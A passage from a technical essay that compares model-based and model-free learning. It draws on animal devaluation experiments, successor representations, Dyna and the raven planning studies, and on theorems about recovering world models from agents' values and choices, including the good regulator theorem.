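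In a second experiment, half the rats tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test, and these rats did cut back on the earlier action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat must taste the sucrose again after the illness to learn that it has become unpleasant, and that the new value does not affect actions some distance from the reward until then. They attribute the drop in the later action to a separate, Pavlovian process. Robert Rescorla had earlier found that one pairing with illness could reduce an action without further tasting, but the actions in that experiment came immediately before the food. If Balleine and colleagues are right, a rat can fail the test even though it knows what its action causes, because it has not yet learned that the sucrose is now unpleasant.

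### Storing where an action leads

The stored value of 9 combines how soon and how often the agent will enter each later state with how much reward it will get there. A successor representation keeps these two kinds of information apart. It is a table of how often the agent will visit each future state, with later visits counting for less. For an action a in state s, the entry for a future state s′ is:

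M(s, a, s′) = E[I(Sₜ₊₁ = s′) + γI(Sₜ₊₂ = s′) + γ²I(Sₜ₊₃ = s′) + …]

Here I is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 if it is not. At the fork, the table looks like this:

| Action at S | L | R | Cheese room | Water room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent also stores the reward for entering each state: 0 for the passages, 10 for the cheese room and 8 for the water room. It calculates the value of an action by multiplying each entry by the matching reward and adding the results, which gives 9 for left and 7.2 for right, as before.

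An agent can learn this table the same way it learns values, by treating each visit to a state as a reward of 1. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* builds on it to explain how the brain's ordinary machinery for learning values could produce choices that look model-based.

When the cheese loses its value, the agent changes one stored reward from 10 to 0. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent immediately turns right and passes the test without simulating any steps.

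It fails a different test. Suppose the cheese is still good, but the experimenter swaps the rooms at the ends of the passages, so that L now leads to the water and R to the cheese. The experimenter repeatedly starts the agent in each passage until it has learned where each one leads, then puts it back at the fork. The agent should now go right, but this is its first time at the fork since the swap, so its entries for going left and right have not changed.

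| Agent | Values after the cheese becomes worthless (left, right) | Values after the rooms swap (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 9, 7.2: goes left | 9, 7.2: goes left |
| Successor representation | 0, 7.2: goes right | 9, 7.2: goes left |
| Forward search | 0, 7.2: goes right | 7.2, 9: goes right |

Experience at the fork might not correct the mistake either. Each trip to the left moves the value of going left halfway towards 7.2, from 9 to 8.1, then 7.65 and so on, but never below the outdated 7.2 for going right. An agent that always chooses the passage with the higher value would keep going left. It would have to try going right occasionally to find out that the cheese is there.

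A successor representation also depends on how the agent has been behaving. Suppose passage R has a side door to a room worth 1, which the agent never enters because the water is worth 8. If the reward in that room rises to 20, going right becomes worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. But the agent's table lists no future visits to the side room, so the agent still values going right at 7.2. Researchers call this policy revaluation, because the best choice at the fork depends on the agent acting differently later.

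Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people respond differently to changed rewards than to changed routes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again, starting from the second stimulus. In the reward condition, the two rewards are swapped. In the transition condition, the third stimuli are swapped, but each keeps its reward. Participants then say which of the two opening stimuli they would rather start from. They have not seen either one since the change, and in both conditions the better choice has reversed.

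A planner with an accurate model should adapt equally well to changed rewards and changed transitions, whereas a pure successor representation should adapt only to changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted to both, but better to changed rewards. This suggests that people store predictions about which states will follow, but combine them with something more flexible.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) also simulates another possible explanation, in which a model-based learner updates its model of rewards faster than its model of transitions. Suppose the learning rates are 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. One taste of bad cheese would lower that reward from 10 to 1, and the agent would turn right at the fork. But after one run from each swapped passage, the agent would still estimate a 70% chance that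 L leads to the cheese and would go left. It would turn right only after a second run from each. A difference between the two conditions is therefore evidence for a successor representation only if people had enough experience to learn the new transitions.

### Retraining stored values between choices

An agent that chooses entirely from stored values can also pass both tests if it updates those values beforehand. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed such a design, called Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna agent has a world model but uses it only between choices. It picks a state and action it has experienced before, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and applies the ordinary learning rule as if the step had really happened.

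Suppose a Dyna agent learns in its cage that the cheese is worthless. It first simulates going forward from L, and the value of that action falls from 10 to 5. It then simulates going left at the fork. The new estimate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of going left falls from 9 to 6.75. When the agent next reaches the fork, it compares 6.75 for left with 7.2 for right and turns right. If it had simulated the two steps in the opposite order, the value of going left would have stayed at 9, and the agent would have needed another round of simulation to change its choice.

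Replaying old memories exactly as they happened would not help here, because the cheese was worth 10 in all of them. Replay does help if the agent has met the change further along the route. If it starts one run in L and finds that the cheese is now worthless, the value of going forward from L falls to 5. Replaying an old memory of stepping from the fork into L then lowers the value of that step too. Stored memories can therefore partly substitute for a world model.

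Gershman and colleagues looked for this process in people, using a task in which Dyna should change a person's choice but ordinary model-free learning and correct planning should not. Participants first learned that choosing one image led to a green screen and choosing the other to a blue screen. They then made 20 choices between the images without going on to either screen, earning 2 cents for the first image and 1 cent for the second. Next they practised on the two screens alone and learned that choices paid 1 or 2 cents on the green screen and 10 or 25 cents on the blue one. Finally, they chose between the original images ten more times without seeing what they earned.

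These last choices again paid only 2 cents or 1 cent, because participants did not go on to the coloured screens. A planner who understood this would keep choosing the 2-cent image. A model-free learner would do the same, because it never experienced an image and the rewards on the screen it led to in one unbroken sequence. But a Dyna agent would have replayed the step from the 1-cent image to the blue screen, raising its stored value for that image.

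Participants moved strongly towards the 1-cent image in every experiment. In some conditions they also had to count high-pitched tones, which takes up working memory and so should leave less capacity for replay or planning.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose the 1-cent image before | Chose it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Counting during screen practice | 11% | 41% |
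| 2 | 30 practice trials, no counting | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | 30 practice trials, counting | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 practice trials, no counting | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 practice trials, counting | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | Counting, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Counting, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A | No counting | 17% | 55% |
| 4A | Counting during final choices | 12% | 46% |
| 4B | No counting, clearer instructions | 10% | 46% |
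| 4B | Counting during final choices, clearer instructions | 8% | 48% |

In the first experiment, with 119 participants, counting tones during practice reduced the shift. In the second, with 172, extra practice made up for the counting. In the third, all 106 participants counted tones during practice. A short rest with piano music before the final choices increased the shift, although participants learned nothing new about the rewards during the rest. This fits Dyna well, because a quiet period gives time for more replay.

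The fourth pair of experiments, with 132 participants in all, tested whether the shift arose because participants misunderstood the last phase and were planning two steps ahead when they made their final choices. This was plausible because the original instructions had told them to take the later screens into account. Participants now counted tones during the final choices, which should have interfered with any planning, but the shift was about the same with and without counting. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about 4 to 1 in experiment 4A and 5 to 1 in 4B, where the instructions stated plainly that the final payments did not depend on the later screens.

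This is good evidence that participants did much of the work before the final choices. It is weaker evidence for replay, because a participant could have used the practice or the rest to think "the second image leads to the quarters" and then remembered the conclusion. Gershman and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out every alternative to Dyna.

### Habits that look like plans

Devaluation can be tested only once per subject, because the subject soon learns about the change directly. The two-step task is meant to avoid this limit by producing a small revaluation on every trial. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the task and examines how far it can be trusted. In the original version, action A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the rest, while action B does the opposite. Each state then offers a further choice,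 with reward probabilities that drift slowly.

Trials with a rare transition help distinguish simple model-free learners from planners. Suppose a participant chooses A, reaches b through a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b. Researchers therefore look at how often participants repeat a choice after each combination of reward and transition.

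Planning helps little in this version of the task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found that planning brings no advantage. Animals may not bother with a demanding strategy under these conditions, so Akam and colleagues considered a simpler task with clearer differences in probability. The usual transition happens 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this task, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

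But the clearer task made the usual analysis misleading. The simple model-free learner now seemed to respond to the transitions, even though its learning rule did not use them. A learner that already strongly prefers the better action is likely to repeat it, and is also likely to see a common transition and a reward. Rewarded common transitions therefore tend to be followed by repeated choices. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removes this error.

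A model-free learner is harder to distinguish from a planner when it has a better description of its situation. An animal need not treat every trial as starting from the same state. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free learner whose state included where the last trial had ended and whether it had brought a reward. This agent learned four fixed responses: after a reward in a, choose A; after a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in a, choose B; and after no reward in b, choose A. If it chooses A, reaches b through a rare transition and is rewarded, it chooses B next, as a planner would, even though it has no information about where A and B lead. Researchers can detect this strategy because only the latest trial affects the agent's choice.

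A more sophisticated agent estimates which of the two states currently has the higher chance of reward, and makes a fixed choice for each. If it begins undecided and wins in state a, it assigns an 80% probability to a being the better state. A second win there raises this to 94%, and a loss then brings it back to 80% (ignoring the small chance that the states have switched), so the agent keeps choosing A after a single loss. It behaves much like a planner and wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas a typical human participant completes about 200 trials.

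Akam and colleagues do not think this undermines most of the human findings, because experimenters usually explain the structure of the task and participants have little time to develop such habits. The problem is more serious for animals that are trained for a long time. One solution is to occasionally change which action usually leads to which state, so that a reward in state a is no longer consistently linked to action A. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design for that reason.

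The agent at the fork could pass a devaluation test in a similar way. Suppose the cheese was spoiled on many training days, and the fork smelled sour on those days. If the smell is part of its state, the agent can store one pair of values for sour days and another for ordinary days. It will then turn right as soon as it smells spoiled cheese, by looking up the stored values. A test rules this out only if the change is new to the subject and there is no familiar cue at the point of choice.

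### Ravens and their bottle caps

The same difficulty underlies a dispute over whether ravens plan. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks with no counterpart in their natural behaviour. A raven could get food by putting a stone into an apparatus in the first task, and by exchanging a bottle cap with a human in the second. Four ravens took part in each task. During training they had five trials with the stone and 35 exchanges with the cap, and they learned that certain other objects were useless.

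In the main experiment, the ravens chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, with no apparatus or trading partner in sight. They could use the object 15 minutes later, in a different place. They chose the stone and then used it in 79% of trials. They took the cap 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 78% of the caps they took. When the wait was 17 hours, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap.

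Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons why this was not habit. First, all the birds chose the useful object on their first trial, before any choice from the tray had brought them food. Second, the delay affected their choices. When the tray also held a small piece of food that they could eat at once, the ravens chose the stone or the cap over the food in about 73% of trials if they had to wait 15 minutes to use the object, and in every trial if they could use it straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the wait should have made no difference if the objects had simply become attractive in themselves.

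Lind's simulation of these experiments uses a learner that passes value back from rewards, much like the agent at the fork. It stores a value for each behaviour towards an object, v, and a value for the object itself, w, and updates both after each step:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn reward value of the next thing the animal encounters, and w′ is its learned value. This is essentially temporal-difference learning without discounting. During training, the cap gains a high value because it leads to the human, who leads to food. The learner therefore prefers the cap on the first test trial. The delay and the tray were new to the ravens on that trial, but they had already exchanged caps for food 35 times.

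Lind also answers the argument from delay by pointing out that the experiment without a wait came last, after the birds had received many more rewards for using the objects. Every correct choice in that experiment also led directly to food, whereas in the others the bird had to wait before using the object it chose. The simulated learner improved in the same way without representing the 15-minute wait.

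The simulation matches the high success rate with the cap but underestimates how well the ravens did with the stone. Its simulated ravens almost never took the small piece of food instead of the cap, while the real ones did so in about a quarter of trials. Lind also had to assume the starting values and the amount of experience with the useless objects. The results show that associative learning could produce the main pattern, and Lind appropriately concludes only that the experiments do not rule it out. However, a version of associative learning without learned values for objects failed, because taking a cap does not itself bring food.

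In reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no natural predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated learner meets this definition, even though it cannot imagine outcomes or simulate different futures. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to call planning. In an earlier study of apes, *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Tomas Persson conceded that their subjects might have chosen an object because it had been heavily reinforced, without connecting that choice to the later exchange.

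Some researchers think that the associative view is too narrow for birds in general. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* treats the ravens as an unsettled case, but describes chicks that can find their way around a barrier without previous experience. The chicks are a reason to doubt that learned values explain everything birds do, though they give little reason to think that ravens foresee a trade.

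A revaluation test would be more informative. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as in the devaluation experiments, so that they cannot learn during the test. An experimenter could make the ravens stop wanting the food they get for bottle caps, doing this away from the trading area, and then offer them the tray. Lind's learner would still take the cap, so a raven that left it on the first trial would give better evidence of foresight than one that saved it for 17 hours.

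### How much a pass or a failure can show

If a subject passes such a test when the change is new to it and impossible to detect at the point of choice, some information about what leads to what must have influenced its choice after the change. A stored value with no further processing cannot explain this. But the information could have been a successor representation, a set of remembered steps or a full world model, and the subject could have used it hours before choosing. Showing that a subject searches ahead at the moment of choice requires intervening at that moment, such as by occupying its working memory, as in Gershman and colleagues' last experiments, or by giving it extra time to think, as researchers have done with neural networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

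Failure shows that the subject's choice did not respond to the change, but it is much weaker evidence about what the subject knows. A rat that has made 500 rewarded presses has had more opportunity to learn what the lever does than a rat that has made 100. The extra training probably did not erase that knowledge, but the rat's pressing no longer depends on it. On Dickinson and Balleine's conditions, the pressing is then a habit. Whether the rat, or a model-free agent that fails in the same way, also lacks a goal depends on what having a goal requires. Similarly, when an artificial agent goes left after the cheese has gone bad, we learn that its choice came from values that did not reflect the change, but its network might still contain information about where each passage leads.

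## Whether learned values and policies contain a model of the world

A model-free agent learns its values from real transitions, so someone might be able to infer the transitions from the values. If so, an agent built without a world model would still contain one, at least in the sense that an outsider could recover it.

### What one value leaves open

Suppose an action has a learned value of 7.2, brings no immediate reward, and can lead to three states, A, B and C, worth 10, 8 and 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Bellman equation requires the next state to be worth 7.2 / 0.9 = 8 on average. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A 80% of the time and to C 20% of the time, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Mixtures of the two also fit, such as 40% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C.

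The Bellman equation gives one linear equation for each state and action, but each possible next state adds an unknown probability. This example has three unknowns and two equations, counting the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. More training would not help determine the probabilities, because 7.2 is already the correct value.

Learning values for a second reward gives another equation. Suppose that under this reward, A, B and C are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the action always leads to B, its value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it leads to A 80% of the time and to C otherwise, its value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If an agent's correct values for the action are 7.2 under the first reward and 4.5 under the second, the action must always lead to B.

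The second reward must give a new equation. Doubling the first reward would double every value and give the same equation again. Changing the discount factor instead may not be enough either. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that, in some environments with four or more states, the values for a single reward do not determine the dynamics, even if they are known for every policy and every discount factor. Values with several discount factors can therefore show when reward will come, as in the dopamine studies, without showing which states the agent will pass through.

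### Recovering the maze from its values

Much of this ambiguity disappears if nothing in the world is random. Adamczyk (2025) shows in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* that a single value function can then be enough. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

Going left at the fork has a value of 9 and brings no reward, so it must lead to a state worth 10, which can only be passage L. Going forward from L has a value of 10 and brings a reward of 10, so it must lead to a state worth 0. But both rooms are worth 0, so the calculation doesn't determine whether L leads to the cheese or the water.

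Adamczyk's method therefore works only if every state has a different value and the investigator knows the rewards and the discount factor, γ. The values can be slightly wrong, as long as the error is smaller than the narrowest gap between two states' values divided by (2/γ + 2). If γ is 0.9 and the narrowest gap is 1, the error must be below about 0.24. In a test on small tables, the method identified every next state correctly when the values were precise. If several states share a value, Adamczyk suggests listing the candidate next states under several value functions and keeping only those on every list.

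Different states often have the same value. In a maze with one goal and no randomness, a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so any two places three steps from the goal have the same value. Letcher and colleagues object that Adamczyk's version of the condition rarely holds in continuous spaces.

The tie between the two rooms disappears if we attach each reward to the state the agent enters, as Letcher and colleagues do, and add it to that state's discounted value.

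| State entered | Reward on entering | Value of the state | Reward + 0.9 × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| L | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Cheese room | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Water room | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The five totals are all different, so each stored action value matches exactly one state. At the fork, going left has a value of 9 and must lead to L, while going right has a value of 7.2 and must lead to R. The values of 10 and 8 in the passages match the cheese room and the water room, which completes the map of the maze. Letcher and colleagues prove that this method works for almost every reward function in a finite world without randomness. A maze with a single rewarded goal can be an exception because different states can have the same total, but adding a little random noise to the rewards removes these ties.

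This calculation does not show that the agent's table contained the map, because it also used the rewards and the discount factor. The simplest model-free agent stores no rewards. The calculation also depends on nothing being random. Otherwise, a value of 9 for going left would fit an even chance of landing directly in either room, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

The recovered map can also be wrong. In the test where the experimenter swaps the two rooms and retrains the agent only from the passages, going forward from L now has a value of 8 and going forward from R has a value of 10, but the values at the fork are still 9 for left and 7.2 for right. The total for L is now 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the total for R is 9. The same calculation therefore gives a map in which left leads to R and right leads to L, although the agent has never gone left and arrived in R. The method finds a world in which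 all of the agent's values would be correct, and when some of those values are out of date, that may be a world the agent has never experienced. Letcher and colleagues informally call the recovered model the agent's "beliefs", but this case is a good reason not to take the term literally.

### How many rewards are enough

When actions have random results, one reward is usually too few. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world, it is enough in almost all cases to have values for as many rewards as there are states. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. If an action has at most N possible results, N − 1 rewards are enough when the investigator knows which results are possible, and 2N − 1 when they do not. The action that could lead to A, B or C has three possible results, so two rewards were enough to determine where it led.

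The simplest suitable set has one reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 for entering that state. If γ is 0, the value of an action under the reward for B is the probability that the action leads directly to B. If γ is higher, later visits count too. When the agent behaves the same way under every reward function, these values form a successor representation, and we can remove the later visits by subtraction. In the successor table for the fork, the entries for going left are 1 for L and 0.9 for the cheese room. The entry for going forward from L is 1 for the cheese room. Subtracting 0.9 times the second set of entries from the first leaves only a 1 for L, which is where going left leads.

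For continuous worlds, most of the proofs require goals that cover a whole region of the space, although finitely many goals are sometimes enough when nothing is random. Errors in the values cause errors in the recovered probabilities, which can be much larger if the rewards are nearly redundant.

Letcher and colleagues' practical method, P-learning, reverses Q-learning, the usual way of learning action values. It keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guessed model until the model's transitions fit them. At each step, it predicts the next state with this model, adds the reward there to the state's discounted value, and compares the total with the stored value of the action. It then changes the model to reduce the difference.

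If several models fit the values, the one P-learning finds depends partly on its first guess. For the action worth 7.2, a version that starts from one third each for A, B and C, and keeps the numbers valid as probabilities, would settle on about 48%, 40% and 12%. These probabilities fit the value perfectly, even if the action in fact always leads to B.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on agents trained without a model. In a grid of four connected rooms, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when movement was predictable, from four when wind sometimes pushed the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals for the position of the fingertip, far fewer than their theorems require for a continuous space. The agents' values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared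 error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that training pushes the values to be consistent with one another across real transitions, which is possible even when they are far from the true returns.

The team then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies performed almost optimally on three new goals: reaching a fingertip position twice as far out, holding a given pair of joint angles, and rotating at a given speed. The speed result is the most surprising because no training goal had involved speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that scored better on their training goals yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error.

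In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, one agent trained on four goals for position and another on four goals for speed. The world models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The errors the models share might also come from P-learning, which both recoveries used. The recovery method has not been tried on very large finite environments, and it does not cover agents that see only part of their situation or that do not learn action values.

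### What the best actions reveal

Someone watching an agent sees its actions but not its values. Batra (2026) asks in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* how much of the dynamics we could recover if we knew only the best actions for each possible reward of a certain kind.

If rewards can depend only on the state, the best actions may reveal very little about how the world works. In one of Batra's examples, there are two states, 0 and 1, and action b is always more likely than action a to lead to state 1. Action b is therefore best whenever state 1 has the higher reward, and action a is best whenever state 0 does. From state 0, the chance of reaching state 1 might be 60% with b and 20% with a, or it might be 50% with b and 40% with a. The best actions would be the same in both worlds, whatever rewards the states had.

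Rewards that can also depend on the action are more informative, because we can add a bonus for taking action a and raise it until a is the best choice. Batra proves that the best actions for all such rewards determine how much better any action is than any other under every fixed policy, but they do not determine the probabilities. The two models below, built from Batra's formula with γ = 0.8, have the same best actions for every reward on states and actions.

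| State and action | Chance that state 0 comes next, model 1 | Chance that state 0 comes next, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, a | 75% | 75% |
| State 0, b | 30% | 25% |
| State 1, a | 40% | 50% |
| State 1, b | 13% | 20% |

Suppose being in state 0 brings a reward of 1 on each step, and the agent will always take action a after its present choice. In model 1, state 0 is worth 1.39 more than state 1, and choosing a over b in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by 45 percentage points. The advantage of a is therefore 0.8 × 0.45 × 1.39 = 0.5. In model 2, choosing a raises that chance by 50 points, but state 0 is worth only 1.25 more, so the advantage is still 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.5. The differences between the two models always offset each other in this way. With two states and two actions there are four unknown probabilities, and knowing the best actions still leaves a two-dimensional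 family of possible models. More actions per state narrow the range, but do not reduce it to a single model.

Rewards that depend on the next state usually determine the dynamics completely. If two models give different probabilities for where action a leads, we can choose a reward for the results of a that averages zero in one model but not in the other, then check whether a is better than some other action. This works in every state with more than one action. In a state with only one action, the transition probabilities can remain undetermined only if rewarding visits to that state would never change the best action anywhere. Each passage in the maze has only one action, for example, but rewarding visits to L would make going left the best choice at the fork, so L's transition can be determined.

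Batra's results assume that we know the best actions for infinitely many rewards, which no record of real behaviour could supply. Even so, the two models in the table show that an agent could make every decision of a certain kind correctly while using the wrong probabilities, so good choices are weaker evidence of accurate foresight than they seem.

### Agents that accept many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of the world, because anyone could recover an accurate one from its choices. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. Their argument implies that this cannot be true of a sufficiently general agent, although agents that handle many tasks without an explicit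 model seem to support it.

Their theorem concerns goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as an input. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. (This δ is a failure rate, not the prediction error from temporal-difference learning.) If the best agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

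Suppose we want to estimate how often action a in state s leads to state s′, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with a, and then at most k of its next ten tries at a in s must lead to s′. Or it can start with another action, b, and then more than k of the ten must lead to s′. Its first action shows which option it chose. When k is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success and the second has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent starts with b. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it starts with a. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ at 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

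For any goal depth n greater than 1, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each try uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the agent's first action uses one more, so a depth of 51 allows 25 tries. If the agent is perfect and the true probability is 0.5, the error at that depth is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. Halving this bound to 0.05 takes a depth of 201. Greater depth can also make up for lack of skill. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same bound of 0.1 if it keeps up that rate to a depth of 501.

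The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. With a depth of 51 and a true probability of 0.01, the error could be almost 0.02, nearly twice the true probability. An agent can therefore do well without any accurate information about unlikely transitions. It also doesn't need to encode which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If a light always comes on at the same moment a bell rings, the transition probabilities are the same whichever one triggers the other. The difference matters only to an agent that has to act after the connection between them is cut.

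Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

| Goal depth setting | Mean error after 500 steps of experience | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
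| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The procedure recovered fairly accurate models even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But these agents were model-based. They learned a model from random movement and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but it doesn't show whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

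A second theorem shows that long goals matter, because an agent whose goals concern only the next step can choose perfectly without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. It only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, which is the same action whether the chances are 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. The theorem is about what we can learn from the agent's choices. If the agent chose by learning a value for each of these goals with γ at 0, as a model-free agent might, those values would be the transition probabilities.

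### Random choice, hidden states and uneven skill

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. An agent that chooses at random sometimes begins with a and sometimes with b, so the investigator looks for the value of k at which a becomes the more likely choice. The agent has to succeed more than half as often as the best possible one, because otherwise it could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than in the original theorem. For 25 tries, a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original.

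Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one success and a run of failures. If the true probability of success is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) to one success (20%), but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (17%). Those two choices alone place the probability between about 0.19 and 0.20.

The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it cannot tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that once the agent has made its first choice, it can meet these goals by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually try the action in the right state often enough. Only the first choice takes skill, because it requires the right odds and some arithmetic. The agent might even achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes notes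 that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, and that it does fail if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. The theorem is therefore less impressive as evidence of foresight, because the agent's choices in the test depend on the transition probability but it need not be able to find its way anywhere.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is at least moderately good at every goal in the test. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unrealistic for long goals. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, and its choices depend only on the goal and its present state, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on a task would succeed about 0.5% as often as an optimal agent if it had to repeat the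 task 50 times.

Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, which locates the probability more precisely. With ten tries and a true probability of 0.7, a perfect agent switches its choice at r = 7, and the estimate is 7.5 / 11 = 0.68. The error for a perfect agent is at most 1 / (2(n + 1)), where n is the number of tries. In a comparison at n = 100, their bound was 0.67%, against 5.31% for Richens and colleagues. That comparison uses Richens and colleagues' bound for agents of any skill, but they also derive an error for highly skilled agents that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

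Lu and colleagues certify a transition by checking whether the agent's choices fit its true probability, which they must already know or be able to estimate well. Their method is therefore better suited to auditing an agent than to discovering how the world works. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed the check. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This agent also planned with a learned model, so the test shows that the method can find the accurate parts of a model that the agent was using.

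Without such a check, an investigator can always explain away poor performance. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, the investigator can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as good. We did this when we worked backwards from the out-of-date values in the maze and found a world where going left leads to R.

### The good regulator theorem

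The idea that successful control requires a model predates most of reinforcement learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning it has the same structure.

Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows much less than this. Under its assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But the mapping could assign the same action to every state. For example, if one heating setting were best for a building in all weather, a dial fixed at that setting would count as a model of the building.

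John Wentworth makes a similar criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proposes a repair. If a regulator can keep only limited information about what it has observed, the smallest regulator that performs optimally may have to build an internal model. The pressure to build a model then comes from limited capacity as well as from the need to perform well.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) keeps the original slogan but weakens its meaning. It proves that a system is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in a roughly Bayesian way. This interpretation is optional, and a simpler one may be more useful. The environment in the interpretation does not have to be the real one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because the recovered probabilities must be close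 to the true ones. It also differs from theorems that ascribe beliefs and a utility function to anyone with coherent preferences, which do not require the beliefs to be accurate. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues covers far fewer agents, because it applies only to those that succeed at a wide range of goals, and a regulator with one fixed task does not have to do this.

### Encoding a model and using it

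The agent at the fork is closer to a regulator with one task than to a general agent. It has learned from one reward and cannot take another goal, so the many-goal theorem does not apply to it. Its policy of going left would be equally good in any maze where left is better. Its values contain more information. With the rewards and the right assumptions, we could recover the whole map from them, but the agent has no procedure for doing this.

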